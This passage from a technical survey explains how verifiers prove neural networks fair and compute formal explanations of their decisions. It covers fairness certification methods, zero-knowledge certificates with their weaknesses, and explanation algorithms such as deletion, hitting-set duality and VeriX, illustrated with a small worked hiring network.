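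The number of versions can also be very large. In a newer Adult dataset, the protected attributes (age, marital status, race, native country and sex) give 212,380 combinations. FETA uses mixed-integer programming to find versions with the opposite decision and stops once it has found enough to settle the vote. A decision on this dataset still took about two minutes on average, compared with less than half a second on German Credit and Law School.

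Voting alone lowered accuracy on Law School from 82.72% to 74.36%, barely above the 72.98% from always predicting the most common outcome. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore also retrain the network. For a sample of training examples, they find the version of the person that the network treats most differently and add it to the training data with the original label. With both retraining and voting, accuracy rose to 84.14%, and decisions on the newer Adult data took about 10 seconds. Retraining without voting does not prove the network fair, and 7.64% of people in the Law School test data still had a version that received a different decision.

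### What fairness costs in accuracy

All five approaches report results on German Credit and some version of Adult:

| Method | Accuracy on German Credit | Accuracy on Adult | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCIFR, with tolerance | 76.0% → 70.0% | 83.3% → 81.3% | each certified person |
| CertiFair, strict form | 75.3% → 72.7% | 84.6% → 82.3% | 93% and 98% of regions |
| Correct-by-construction, sex | 75.5% → 75.0% | 83.3% → 83.2% | the starting network |
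| ProF, sex | 72.7% → 69.7% | 85.2% → 82.5% | 100 people and those similar to them |
| FETA, retraining and voting | 76.7% → 75.3% | 81.6% → 79.5% (newer data) | every input |

The methods use different networks, protected attributes and definitions of similarity, so the falls are only roughly comparable. German Credit is also too small a dataset for ranking the methods, since ProF's loss of three percentage points there amounts to nine people in a test set of 300.

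On the Adult dataset, most methods lose two to three points of accuracy. The correct-by-construction method loses almost none, but it doesn't prove anything about the trained network. Some of the loss may come from allowing similar people to have small numerical differences. When they could differ only in categorical attributes, LCIFR lost 0.2 points on Adult and still certified everyone in the test data. However, CertiFair's accuracy was almost the same with and without a tolerance for numerical differences.

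### Why not ignore the inputs or leave out the attribute?

The easiest way to make a network provably fair is to have it give everyone the same decision. Ruoss and colleagues concede that individual fairness allows a network to treat all individuals "similarly badly". ProF's conditions also always allow this solution, because setting every weight in the last layer to zero satisfies them. ProF avoids it only because it searches for the smallest change. A proof of fairness is therefore of little use unless we also know the network's accuracy and its rate of favourable decisions.

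Leaving out the protected attribute is a more serious alternative. A strictly fair network's decisions depend only on the other features, so a network without the attribute as an input could make the same decisions. We can convert an existing network by always giving it the same value for the attribute. If we enter every applicant to the hiring network as a woman, we remove all six unfair pairs and get the same decisions as a vote that resolves ties in favour of acceptance. This requires one run of the network and no solver. For strict fairness, a more elaborate method is worthwhile only if it gives better decisions.

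Mohammadi and colleagues compared FETA with a network trained without the protected attributes, and FETA was more accurate on all three data sets, with 84.14% against 74.19% on Law School. But the network without the attributes got 50 rounds of training, using only 2% of the Law School data, whereas FETA started from a network already trained on the full training set. The difference in accuracy may be due more to the amount of training than to the attributes. Neither Zhang and Sun nor Ma and colleagues include a network trained without the attributes in their comparisons.

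Leaving out the attribute doesn't ensure fairness with a tolerance, because people who differ slightly in other features can still get different decisions. LCIFR, CertiFair and ProF can all prove this kind of fairness, at least for some people or regions.

A network that isn't given the protected attribute may still use a proxy for it, and a proof of the strict form doesn't rule this out. LCIFR can cover a suspected proxy if the regulator's rule also treats people who differ in that proxy as similar.

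## Why should an outsider believe a fairness certificate?

Almost every proof described so far requires the network's weights, which companies rarely publish. The company that owns the network usually runs the verifier and reports the result to applicants and regulators, who have to trust that the verifier is correct and that the company verified the network it actually uses. Researchers have tackled the first problem with proofs that a separate program can check, and the second with cryptography.

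### Rounding can change a decision

Verifiers usually treat a network as a set of exact formulas, but a computer rounds its results. As the 80% rule example showed, in exact arithmetic the hiring network rejects the man with a score of 1 and no experience, but in double precision it accepts him. Single precision, which is common in neural networks, has larger rounding errors, but here they cancel out and his output is exactly 0, as in exact arithmetic. Some processors can do a multiplication and a subtraction together and round only once. If they do this in the last step, his single-precision output is about 7.5 × 10^−9 and the network accepts him.

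The network accepts the woman with the same record in all of these cases, so whether it treats this pair equally depends on the hardware. Its compliance with the 80% rule also depends on the hardware.

The verifier's own calculations also involve rounding. A well-designed verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, which keeps the limits valid for the exact formulas. To cover the deployed network, it must also calculate how large that network's rounding error can be and prove that the output stays further than that from the threshold. This is easy for applicants with scores of 3 or more, whose outputs are at least 0.4. The case of the man with an output of 0 would remain undecided.

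### Checking the verifier's work

Verification algorithms are sound in theory, but their implementations sometimes have bugs, as Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) point out in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*. If a verifier reports a counterexample, anyone with the weights can check it by running the network. A report that no counterexample exists is harder to check, so some verifiers also write a formal proof for an independent program to check.

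Marabou, for example, can record its proof as a tree with a branch for each case. For men with scores of 4 or 5, the proof for the hiring network needs two branches, one for each state of h2. In each branch, the checker only has to put the limits on score and experience into the linear formula for the output and confirm that the lowest result is above 0. It doesn't need the verifier's method for choosing cases, so it can be a much simpler program than the verifier.

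The tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Recording it takes a lot of memory and rules out some of the verifier's shortcuts. Elboher and colleagues want to make proofs smaller by first simplifying the network, which they call abstraction. Their method replaces some neurons with intervals. The proof then has two parts, one showing that the simplified network has the desired property and the other showing that it allows for everything the original can do.

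Suppose we want to prove that the hiring network accepts all men with scores of 4 or 5 and up to 2.5 years of experience. We can replace h2 with the interval from 0 to 0.9. The first part of the proof shows that the output is at least 1.7 − 0.9 = 0.8, and the second shows that h2 never leaves the interval. If we include men with up to five years of experience, the interval has to extend to 1.9 and the output's lower limit falls to −0.2, so the tool would have to restore h2 and try again.

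Elboher and colleagues describe this as work in progress and leave the evaluation for later. A checker of this kind also needs the network's weights, so it can help a regulator with confidential access to them but not an applicant.

### Proving a statement about secret weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its network without revealing anything else about the weights. The company first publishes a commitment, a string computed from the weights and some random numbers. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the company can't feasibly find different weights that match it. The company then proves a statement about the committed weights, for instance that they give a certain applicant an output above 0, and anyone can check the proof.

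If the company publishes a single commitment and attaches a proof to every decision, it can't show one network to the auditor and use another for its customers. With this kind of proof, a dishonest company could still get a false statement accepted, but the probability is negligible.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. The cryptographic methods handle additions and multiplications of whole numbers well, but ReLUs, comparisons and fractions require extra work. Running an ordinary verifier inside such a protocol would be very slow, so researchers have looked for fairness calculations that take little computation to prove.

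### A certificate for one applicant

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that gives each applicant a personal certificate along with the decision. The certificate is a number ε such that everyone whose unprotected features are within distance ε of the applicant's gets the same decision, whatever their protected attributes.

FairProof sets the protected attribute to each possible value in turn, measures how far the applicant is from the decision boundary, and reports the smallest distance. It relies on a ReLU network dividing its inputs into flat-sided regions and being linear within each one. The search starts in the applicant's region and repeatedly crosses the nearest uncrossed side until that side is part of the decision boundary. Proving the exact distance to a side takes a lot of computation, so FairProof uses the distance to the infinite plane containing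 it. That distance is never longer, so the certificate is a proved lower bound on the true ε.

The woman with a score of 3 and five years of experience gets an output of 1.0, and the man with the same record gets 0.4. When both hidden neurons are active, dividing an output by √(0.6² + 0.16²), or about 0.62, gives the distance from the boundary. The distances are 1.61 for her and 0.64 for him, so her certificate is the smaller distance, 0.64. The true value is 0.67, because the closest point on the extended boundary would require more than five years of experience.

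The proof steps that Yadav and colleagues list seem to omit a necessary check. If the woman had a score of 2, the network would accept her and reject the corresponding man, so she should not get a certificate. But she is 0.64 from the boundary and he is 0.32 from it on the other side, so the listed steps would give her a certificate of 0.32. An implementation can fix this by also proving that all versions of the applicant get the same decision.

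The tested networks were tiny, with at most ten hidden neurons. On German Credit, a certificate took 1.17 minutes to produce on average and was only 43.5 kilobytes. Before issuing any certificates, the company also has to find a point in every region and on every side, and the number of regions and sides grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The certificate hides the weights but reveals how many sides the search crossed.

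### Larger networks

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) avoids the exponential growth by using bound propagation. Its system, PANDA, computes the bounds outside the cryptographic protocol and then proves only that they are valid. For instance, to show that a straight line lies above a ReLU throughout an interval, PANDA only has to prove that the two meet at both ends. It can handle networks with 2.9 million parameters, and checking a proof for one of them takes 10 to 14 seconds.

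These large networks classify images, and the proofs are about robustness. The tests included only one network from fairness research, FairProof's small one for the Adult data. PANDA produced a proof for it in about half the time FairProof needed, although FairProof's proof was much smaller and quicker to check. On an image classifier with 20 neurons per hidden layer, FairProof couldn't complete any of five queries, while PANDA took about 23 seconds per query. A personal fairness certificate requires little more than one robustness proof for each value of the protected attribute, so PANDA could probably produce such a certificate for a much larger network than FairProof can.

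PANDA is not yet ready to protect a real company's network. The released code omits the steps that hide the weights, though Zhong and colleagues expect adding them to increase proving time by only a small constant factor. PANDA also replaces the weights with rounded whole numbers, and it proves conditions on these numbers rather than on the floating-point network. The resulting bounds mostly differed from an ordinary verifier's by a few per cent or less, but by 12.6% on the Adult network, where PANDA used lower precision. Zhong and colleagues have not proved how much the rounding can affect the result. They mention a competing system, Azkaban, that accounts for the rounding but takes longer and produces much larger proofs.

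### Certificates for groups

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, prove a limit on the gap between two groups' average predicted probabilities. For a model without hidden layers, the limit is:

gap ≤ 0.25 × |w · d| + 0.5 × (|w| · r)

Here w stands for the weights, d for the difference between the groups' average features, and r for how far any person's features can be from their group's average. A regulator could get d and r from census statistics. For deeper networks, FairZK does a similar calculation for each layer. It never has to prove an individual prediction, so it can handle a network with 47 million parameters on a laptop.

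The limit is too loose to rule out any amount of unfairness. Its second term is positive even if the two groups have identical features, and the excess builds up from layer to layer. For the nine networks tested, the limits ranged from 9.95 to 2,021.59, although a gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the limit as a score for comparing networks with the same architecture, but even this is unreliable. Between two networks for the Adult data, the measured gap fell from 0.095 to 0.007, but the score fell only from 56.99 to 54.79.

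OATH, a system by Franzese and colleagues, measures the gap on actual predictions instead. While the network is in use, an auditor collects commitments to customers' queries and the network's answers, and can later demand proofs that the answers are correct and fair overall. This gives a meaningful figure, but every prediction in the sample needs its own proof. The proving times show the difference:

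| System | What the company proves | Network | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | one applicant's ε | 10 hidden neurons | 66 seconds |
| PANDA | robustness at one data point | 10 hidden neurons | 35 seconds |
| PANDA | robustness for one image | 2.9 million parameters | 4 to 6 minutes |
| FairZK | a score for two groups | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
| OATH | the gap over 7,600 predictions | 62,000 parameters | about 4 days (estimated by Zhang and colleagues) |

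Confidential-PROFITT, by Shamsabadi and colleagues, applies only to decision trees. A company commits to a tree and its training data, then proves that the paths people in the data take through the tree meet certain limits on group unfairness.

### Fair only on the test data

A zero-knowledge proof can be correct and still mislead if the statement it proves is too narrow. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows this for schemes that certify a model on a reference dataset. A company that knows or can influence the dataset before committing to its model can prepare one that is fair on that dataset but unfair to other people. The commitment doesn't prevent this, because the company does use the certified model.

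In tests of decision trees on three datasets, with sex as the protected attribute, the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable decisions could be close to 0 on the reference data and close to 1 on new people from the same population. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and reference data didn't reliably expose the problem. Preliminary experiments suggest that neural networks have the same weakness.

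Luck and colleagues found that six of nine published schemes for certifying accuracy, fairness or privacy are at least partly vulnerable. Confidential-PROFITT is one of them, because it assumes that the company commits to its true training data. OATH's initial check is vulnerable if the company chooses the data, but its later checks use real customers' queries. FairProof avoids the problem because it doesn't use a reference dataset. However, it issues certificates only as people apply, so a regulator can't use it to check whether a network is fair before the company deploys it.

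FairZK was not among the nine. It doesn't test the network on individual records, but its result applies only to people who fit the summary statistics.

As a remedy, Luck and colleagues propose that the company commit to its model before the auditor draws a fresh random sample. The company then proves how the model performs on that sample. If the sample contains 10,000 people, the measured error rate is within two percentage points of the true rate with more than 99.9% probability. Luck and colleagues derive a similar guarantee for demographic parity. The company usually sees the sample during the audit, so the auditor needs new data for each audit or additional cryptography to keep the sample hidden.

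### What a certificate has to state

An outsider can check a certificate only if it states exactly what the company proved. It has to identify the version of the model and any code that prepares the inputs, for example through the commitment. FairProof's tests rescaled every feature by its standard deviation, so an ε of 0.5 would mean little to an applicant who didn't know this. The certificate has to give the range of inputs it covers and the definition of fairness, including the protected attributes and any tolerance. If it concerns groups, it has to describe the population or dataset. For a dataset, it also has to state who chose it and whether the company had committed to its model before that choice. It has to specify the arithmetic, including the precision and what happens when an output is exactly at the threshold.

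For the hiring network, a checkable certificate could state that the committed weights, evaluated in single precision, give a woman and a man with the same record the same decision. It would define acceptance as an output above 0 and cover applicants with scores from 3 to 5 and zero to five years of experience. Every output for these applicants is at least 0.4, so the certificate would also hold in double precision. If it included applicants with a score of 2, it would be false in either precision.

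## What is a formal explanation, and how does a verifier compute one?

Even a valid fairness certificate does not explain why the network accepted or rejected a particular applicant. A formal explanation is a set of the applicant's features that either provably settled the decision or could have reversed it if changed. A verifier can find both kinds of set with queries much like those for local robustness.

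### Enough to settle the decision, or enough to change it

Let v be the applicant's features and M(v) the network's decision. A set S of features is a sufficient explanation if, for every input x in the domain:

if x_i = v_i for every feature i in S, then M(x) = M(v)

We hold the features in S at the applicant's values and let all the others take any value. If the decision never changes, S is sufficient. The set of all features is always sufficient, so only small sets are informative. A sufficient explanation is minimal if dropping any one of its features makes it insufficient, and minimum if no sufficient explanation has fewer features.

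The hiring network shows the difference for a woman with a score of 3 and two years of experience. It accepts everyone with a score of 3, so {score} is sufficient, and no smaller set is. It also accepts every woman with two years of experience, so {sex, experience} is sufficient too. This second set is minimal because neither feature is sufficient alone, since the network rejects some women with more experience and some men with two years of it. It isn't minimum, because {score} is smaller.

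A set C of features is contrastive if changing only those features can change the decision, so that there is some input x with:

x_i = v_i for every feature i outside C, and M(x) ≠ M(v)

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of this kind. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) describes sufficient explanations as answers to "Why?" and contrastive ones as answers to "Why not?". Rejected applicants often ask the second question. The hiring network rejects a man with a score of 2 and four years of experience, and he has three contrastive explanations: {score}, {sex} and {experience}. The network would have accepted him if he had scored one point higher, been of a different sex, or had one year less of experience. A contrastive explanation lists only the features to change, but the input x that the verifier finds also gives their new values.

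### From prime implicants to neural networks

In Boolean logic, a prime implicant of a formula is a set of conditions that guarantees the formula is true, but no longer does if any condition is removed. A classifier with yes-or-no features and two classes is equivalent to a Boolean formula. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) uses this equivalence to explain individual decisions. In its example, a university decides whether to admit a student based on four facts: work experience, whether this is a first application, the entrance exam and the grade average. The classifier admits a student for whom all four are favourable, and this decision has three minimal explanations, each sufficient for admission: work experience and good grades; work experience, a first application and passing the exam; or a first application, passing the exam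 and good grades.

Shih and colleagues first convert the classifier into a decision diagram, a flowchart that tests one feature at a time and ends in yes or no. Finding explanations in the finished diagram is quick, but building it is NP-hard, and the diagram can grow exponentially with the number of features. They tried the method on a classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US Congress from 16 votes. For one Republican, the method found 30 minimal explanations, and the two shortest contained nine votes each.

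*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) extended the approach to neural networks. It skips the diagram, encodes the network as a mixed-integer programme or a set of SMT constraints, and queries a solver. Its term for the result, "abductive explanation", is now common, as are "sufficient reason" and "PI-explanation" (for prime implicant). Shih and colleagues use "PI-explanation" for any minimal explanation, while *Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) also uses it for minimum ones.

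The networks were small, with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons. On twelve data sets with 9 to 32 features, the mixed-integer solver usually found a minimal explanation in less than a second. The explanations kept 60.5% of the features on average, and some predictions depended on every feature. Images were much harder, and for networks that told two handwritten digits apart, one explanation took about 53 seconds and kept about 64% of the 784 pixels.

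Ignatiev and colleagues also explained how four neural networks classified the same Republican, and the explanations contained only three to five votes. They call this impressive and suggest that the networks may generalise better. But the length of an explanation depends on the classifier, and these were different classifiers. If a network's output depended on a single vote, its explanations would always contain just that vote, however badly it predicted.

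### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard method for finding a minimal explanation is the deletion algorithm. It starts by holding every feature at the applicant's value, then goes through the features one by one:

1. Free the next feature, so that it can take any value along with those already free.
2. Ask the verifier whether the decision can now change.
3. If it can, hold the feature at its original value again and keep it in the explanation. If it can't, leave the feature free.

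The question in the second step is an ordinary verification query. The region R contains all inputs that agree with the applicant on the features still held fixed, and the property P is that the decision stays the same. Unlike a fairness query, this query needs only one copy of the network, because we already know the decision to compare with.

Here is the algorithm applied to two women whom the hiring network accepts. The first has a score of 1 and three years of experience, and the second has a score of 5 and five years.

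| Applicant | Feature to free | Features still held | Can the network reject? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 1, 3 years | score | sex, experience | no, the lowest output is 0.12 | drop score |
| | sex | experience | yes, a man with a score of 1 (−0.48) | keep sex |
| | experience | sex | yes, a woman with a score of 1 and 5 years (−0.20) | keep experience |
| Score 5, 5 years | score | sex, experience | yes, a woman with a score of 1 (−0.20) | keep score |
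| | sex | score, experience | no, the lowest output is 1.6 | drop sex |
| | experience | score | no, the lowest output is 1.6 | drop experience |

The first woman's explanation is {sex, experience} and the second's is {score}. Bound propagation is enough for the first query. For women with three years of experience and any score from 1 to 5, h1 is at least 5.6 and h2 is at most 1.0, so the output is at least 0.2 × 5.6 − 1.0 = 0.12.

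The algorithm needs only one pass through the features, because holding more features never makes a sufficient set insufficient. It kept the first woman's sex because freeing it allowed a rejection even with her experience held. Freeing more features afterwards could not rule out that rejection, so the algorithm doesn't need to test sex again.

The order in which the features are freed can change the result. For the woman with a score of 3 and two years of experience, freeing her score first gives {sex, experience}, while freeing it last gives {score}. An explanation that includes sex is therefore not enough to show that the decision was discriminatory. Ignatiev and colleagues saw the effect of order in their images. When the algorithm went through the pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, it discarded the top of the digit and kept the bottom. They call this explanation logically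 correct but concede that it gives users no reasonable hint of why the network chose that digit. Starting with the pixels far from the centre gave different explanations that were just as valid.

The quality of the explanation also depends on the verifier. If the verifier runs out of time on a query, the safe response is to keep the feature. The final set is still sufficient, but it may contain features that a better verifier would have dropped. A sound verifier is therefore enough to guarantee sufficiency, but guaranteeing minimality also requires completeness.

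### Each kind of explanation determines the other

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves that sufficient explanations can be worked out from contrastive ones, and vice versa. The proof builds on Raymond Reiter's theorem from the 1980s about finding the faulty parts of a broken system.

The first woman has two contrastive explanations, {sex} and {experience}. Changing only her sex gets her rejected, and so does changing only her experience, since a fourth year lowers her output to −0.04. Changing only her score never gets her rejected.

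A sufficient explanation must share at least one feature with each of these sets. If it left out sex, her sex could change and the network could reject her. A hitting set is one that overlaps with every set in a collection. The only minimal hitting set for {sex} and {experience} is {sex, experience}, which is the explanation the deletion algorithm found. Conversely, the minimal hitting sets for {sex, experience} are {sex} and {experience}.

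In general, S is sufficient exactly when no combination of changes to the features outside S can change the decision. Equivalently, no contrastive explanation lies wholly outside S, so S shares at least one feature with each of them. The minimal sufficient explanations are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. For the woman with a score of 3 and two years of experience, the contrastive explanations are {score, sex} and {score, experience}. Their minimal hitting sets are {score} and {sex, experience}, which are her two minimal sufficient explanations.

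Bassan and Katz note that if changing a single feature can alter the decision, that feature belongs to every sufficient explanation, whatever order the algorithm uses.

The duality also gives a way to find a minimum explanation. The algorithm keeps a list of sets that any sufficient explanation must hit, proposes a smallest set that hits them all, and asks the verifier whether the proposal is sufficient. If it isn't, the features that differ in the counterexample form a new set for the list. For the same woman, the search could go like this:

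| Proposed explanation | Counterexample | Set added to the list |
|---|---|---|
| empty set | man, score 1, 5 years | {score, sex, experience} |
| {experience} | man, score 1, 2 years | {score, sex} |
| {sex} | woman, score 1, 5 years | {score, experience} |
| {score} | none | |

The last proposal is sufficient, and no smaller set could have hit everything on the list, so {score} is minimum.

### How hard is it to explain a decision?

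For a ReLU network, finding a counterexample to sufficiency is the same NP-hard problem as finding a counterexample in other verification tasks. Bassan stresses in *Formal XAI* that computing even a minimal explanation requires a number of these queries that grows linearly with the number of features. An image with 784 pixels needs 784 of them. The queries also tend to get harder as the algorithm goes on, because each freed feature enlarges the region the verifier has to cover.

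A minimum explanation is harder still to find. To learn whether k features are enough, we have to check whether there is a set of k features that keeps the decision the same for all values of the others. This combination of "there is" and "for all" puts the problem in the class Σ₂ᴾ, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP. Ignatiev and colleagues note that the search may need exponentially many solver calls in the worst case. With 20 features, there are already about a million possible sets.

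In tests by Ignatiev and colleagues, the extra computation needed to find minimum explanations brought little benefit. On a hepatitis data set with 19 features, minimal explanations had 11.4 features on average and took 0.06 seconds, while minimum ones had 9.4 and took 2.9 seconds. On three of the twelve data sets, the search for minimum explanations did not cover all the predictions within the half-hour limit. For the digit images, it found none within an hour. The researchers conclude that the overall advantage of minimum explanations seems questionable.

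Other kinds of classifier can be much easier to explain. Marques-Silva lists decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers among those for which computing a minimal explanation takes only polynomial time. The same is true of monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature never lowers the outcome. For these, we can run the classifier twice, first with all the free features at their lowest values and then with all of them at their highest. If both runs give the same class, every input in between gets that class too. The hiring network isn't monotonic, because more experience sometimes raises the output and sometimes lowers it.

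Random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees, are hard to explain in theory, but solvers have explained forests with thousands of nodes. In 2022, Marques-Silva put the limit for neural networks at a few tens of neurons. Faster algorithms and better verifiers have since raised that limit considerably.

### Explanations within a radius

One way to make the queries easier is to limit how far the free features can move. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, add a distance ε to the definition. A set S is then sufficient if, for every input x:

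if x_i = v_i for every i in S, and x is within distance ε of v, then M(x) = M(v)

If the empty set satisfies this, the network is locally robust at v. Otherwise, the explanation is a set of features that would make the network robust there if they were fixed. The deletion algorithm still works, and the duality still holds. Each query is now a robustness query with some features fixed, so the algorithm can use any robustness verifier that allows features to be fixed.

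The size of the smallest contrastive explanation is itself a measure of robustness. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that a contrastive explanation with k features guarantees an adversarial example that changes at most k features. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) uses this measure to compare two networks that classify small images of the digits 1 and 2. Their accuracy differed by only 1.25%, but the number of features that had to flip to change a decision averaged 11.77 for one and 3.62 for the other.

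An explanation computed within a radius is guaranteed only for inputs within that radius, not for the whole domain. Huang and Marques-Silva give the example of a classifier that outputs 1 if 0 < x1 < 2 and 4x1 ≥ x2 + x3, and 0 otherwise. At the input (1, 1, 1), the output is 1. If the free features can take any value, all three features must be fixed to guarantee this output. If the total change can't exceed 1, fixing x1 is enough, because x2 + x3 can rise only to 3. But {x1} is not an explanation over the whole domain, because the input (1, 3, 3) has the same x1 and the output there is 0.

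The woman with a score of 5 and five years of experience shows how the answer can shift with the radius. Suppose that each free feature can move by up to ε in its own units:

| Radius ε | Minimal sufficient explanations |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | the empty set |
| 3 | {score}, {sex} |
| 4 or more | {score} |

At a radius of 3, being a woman appears to be enough for acceptance, because the only women the network rejects have a score of 1 and lie just outside the radius. The table also contradicts a remark by Huang and Marques-Silva that the number of such explanations never falls as the radius grows, since here it falls from two to one. They do establish that if changing a set of features can alter the decision within one radius, it can also do so within any larger one.

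The explanation also depends on the inputs' units. The hiring network codes sex as 0 or 1, so with a radius below 1 nobody's sex can change, and no minimal explanation will contain it. This is less of a problem for images, where all the pixels share a scale and people worry mainly about small changes.

*Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes the method as giving up global validity for a local definition that existing robustness tools can handle. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) was a forerunner of this idea. It looks for the set of words with the lowest total penalty that guarantees a text classifier's prediction, and users can set the penalty for each word. The restricted version is now common enough that Boumazouza and colleagues use "abductive explanation" to mean an explanation within a radius. Two papers can therefore use the same term for guarantees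 of very different strength.

### The dispute over heuristic explainers

Most explanations in practice come from tools that offer no proof. LIME samples inputs near the one being explained and fits a simple model to the network's outputs. SHAP approximates each feature's Shapley value, a game-theory measure of how much each player contributes to a result. Anchors looks for a set of features that keeps the prediction the same with high probability. None of these tools needs the network's weights. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026), which continues the work of Shih and colleagues, acknowledges that they can scale better than formal methods.

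Marques-Silva's main objection is that their explanations can be false. In one published example, the explanation for a bank's decision fitted both a declined loan application and an approved one. Anchors can produce this kind of result by design. Shih and colleagues describe an anchor as a probabilistic extension of their own explanations, which hold with probability 1. Suppose we require a probability of 90%. The hiring network accepts 28 of the 30 possible women, or 93%, so {sex} is an anchor for the first woman's acceptance. But a woman with a score of 1 and five years of experience also fits that anchor, and the network rejects her. The anchor is accurate for a user who knows the threshold, but it misleads one who takes it for a rule without exceptions.

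The objection to SHAP goes further, because it applies even to exact Shapley values. Marques-Silva and Huang have constructed classifiers for which these values rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. A feature is relevant to a decision if it occurs in at least one minimal sufficient explanation or, equivalently by the duality, in at least one contrastive explanation. This definition also appears in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023).

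The hiring network turns out to be another example. For the woman with a score of 1 and three years of experience, the only minimal explanation is {sex, experience}, so her score is irrelevant. To compute Shapley values, we need the acceptance rate among all applicants who share some of her features, with all 60 combinations equally likely:

| Features shared with her | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|
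| none | 0.833 |
| score | 0.333 |
| sex | 0.933 |
| experience | 0.900 |
| score and sex | 0.667 |
| score and experience | 0.500 |
| sex and experience | 1.000 |
| all three | 1.000 |

A feature's Shapley value is the average change in this rate when we learn the feature, taken over all the orders in which we could learn the three. For the score, this gives:

(0.333 − 0.833)/3 + (0.667 − 0.933)/6 + (0.500 − 0.900)/6 + (1 − 1)/3 = −0.28

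The same calculation gives 0.27 for sex and 0.17 for experience, so the irrelevant feature has the largest absolute value of the three. The ranking gets worse if we average the network's numerical output instead of its decisions. The score then gets −1.16, sex 0.28 and experience −0.02, although experience is in the only minimal explanation and one more year of it would have got her rejected.

A defender of Shapley values can reply that they serve a different purpose. Her score did count against her, since only a third of applicants with a score of 1 are accepted, and its negative Shapley value reflects this. The formal explanation {sex, experience} leaves out the score. If she wanted to know which part of her application was weakest, the Shapley values would help her more than the formal explanation.

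Some evidence also suggests that the two approaches often agree. The 2020 paper on "Why?" and "Why not?" explanations, which Marques-Silva co-wrote, reports a strong correlation between contrastive explanations and SHAP's output. Constructed examples prove that Shapley values can mislead about relevance but don't show how often this happens with trained networks.

The reply works only if users read the numbers as average effects. Many people will assume the feature with the largest value decided the case, and for this woman that would be wrong. Part of the conflict comes from the choice of what to average. Suppose we give a set of features the value 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it isn't, and then compute Shapley values in the usual way. Her sex and experience each get 0.5 and her score gets 0. An irrelevant feature always gets 0 under this rule, because adding it never makes an insufficient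 set sufficient. The drawback is that computing each value now requires a verifier.

Heuristic tools such as LIME and SHAP can also reduce a verifier's work. If one of them picks out a few features as important, a single query can check whether those features are sufficient. If they are sufficient, the deletion algorithm can start from that short list instead of from all the features. If not, the verifier returns an input that matches the applicant on every supposedly important feature but gets a different decision.

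## How large a network can be explained, and are the explanations useful?

The deletion algorithm needs one verifier call per feature. With a limit of 300 seconds per call, explaining the prediction for a 784-pixel image could take 65 hours. Researchers have reduced the time by ordering the pixels better, testing many pixels in one call and making each call easier.

Most of their results are for small images from three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cats and airplanes). The explanations hold only within a radius ε, meaning that each free pixel can change by at most ε on a scale from 0 to 1.

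### Choosing the order

*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) presents a tool that tries to free the least influential pixels first. VeriX changes one pixel at a time, either setting it to 0 or reversing its brightness, and measures how much the network's confidence in its answer falls. It then runs the deletion algorithm from the least to the most sensitive pixel. On MNIST, this order gave explanations of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order. On GTSRB, the reduction was smaller, from 384 pixels to 357.

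Sensitivity can mislead because it reflects only one change per feature. The hiring network accepts the woman with a score of 3 and two years of experience. Reversing her score within the range from 1 to 5 leaves it at 3, so the score appears to have no influence. VeriX would therefore free the score first and end with the explanation {sex, experience} instead of {score}.

FaVeX, the tool that De Palma and colleagues describe, ranks features by how low the output could fall if only that feature were free. For this woman, the lowest outputs are 1.0 for experience, 0.88 for sex and 0.28 for the score. FaVeX would therefore free experience first and then sex, leaving {score} as the explanation. It uses a verifier's bounds for the ranking, so in a larger network the figures are only approximate.

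The order can greatly affect the size of an explanation, though no order was best on every network. On one small traffic-sign network, explanations averaged 737 pixels with VeriX's order and 352 with FaVeX's. VeriX+, the successor to VeriX, uses an order similar to FaVeX's and averaged 357.

None of these orders shows how far an explanation is from the smallest possible one, so Bassan and Katz bound the smallest size from both sides. Any sufficient set of features gives an upper bound. For a lower bound, they look for single features and pairs of features that can change the decision, since every explanation must include each such single feature and at least one feature from each such pair.

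The same woman's contrastive explanations are {score, sex} and {score, experience}, so her smallest sufficient explanation has at least one feature. If the deletion algorithm had returned {sex, experience}, we would know it was at most twice as large as necessary. An image of a digit has 306,936 pairs of pixels to check, although a query with two free pixels is much easier than one with hundreds.

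Bassan and Katz also group features into bundles, such as blocks of neighbouring pixels, and free a whole bundle at a time. This reduces the number of verifier calls and produces explanations made of patches instead of scattered pixels. Boumazouza and colleagues nevertheless describe the approach as significantly slower than VeriX+.

### Freeing many features at once

VeriX+ uses binary search to make fewer verifier calls. Each call checks whether a whole block of pixels can vary together. If so, that one call can replace hundreds. If not, VeriX+ halves the block and checks again. The result is the same as freeing the pixels one by one in the same order.

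Using the same verifier throughout, De Palma and colleagues found that binary search cut the average time per digit from 183 to 65 seconds for a network with 20 hidden neurons. Binary search is less useful when the explanation is large, because most blocks then contain a pixel that has to stay fixed. On their largest network for digits, it took longer than going through the pixels one by one.

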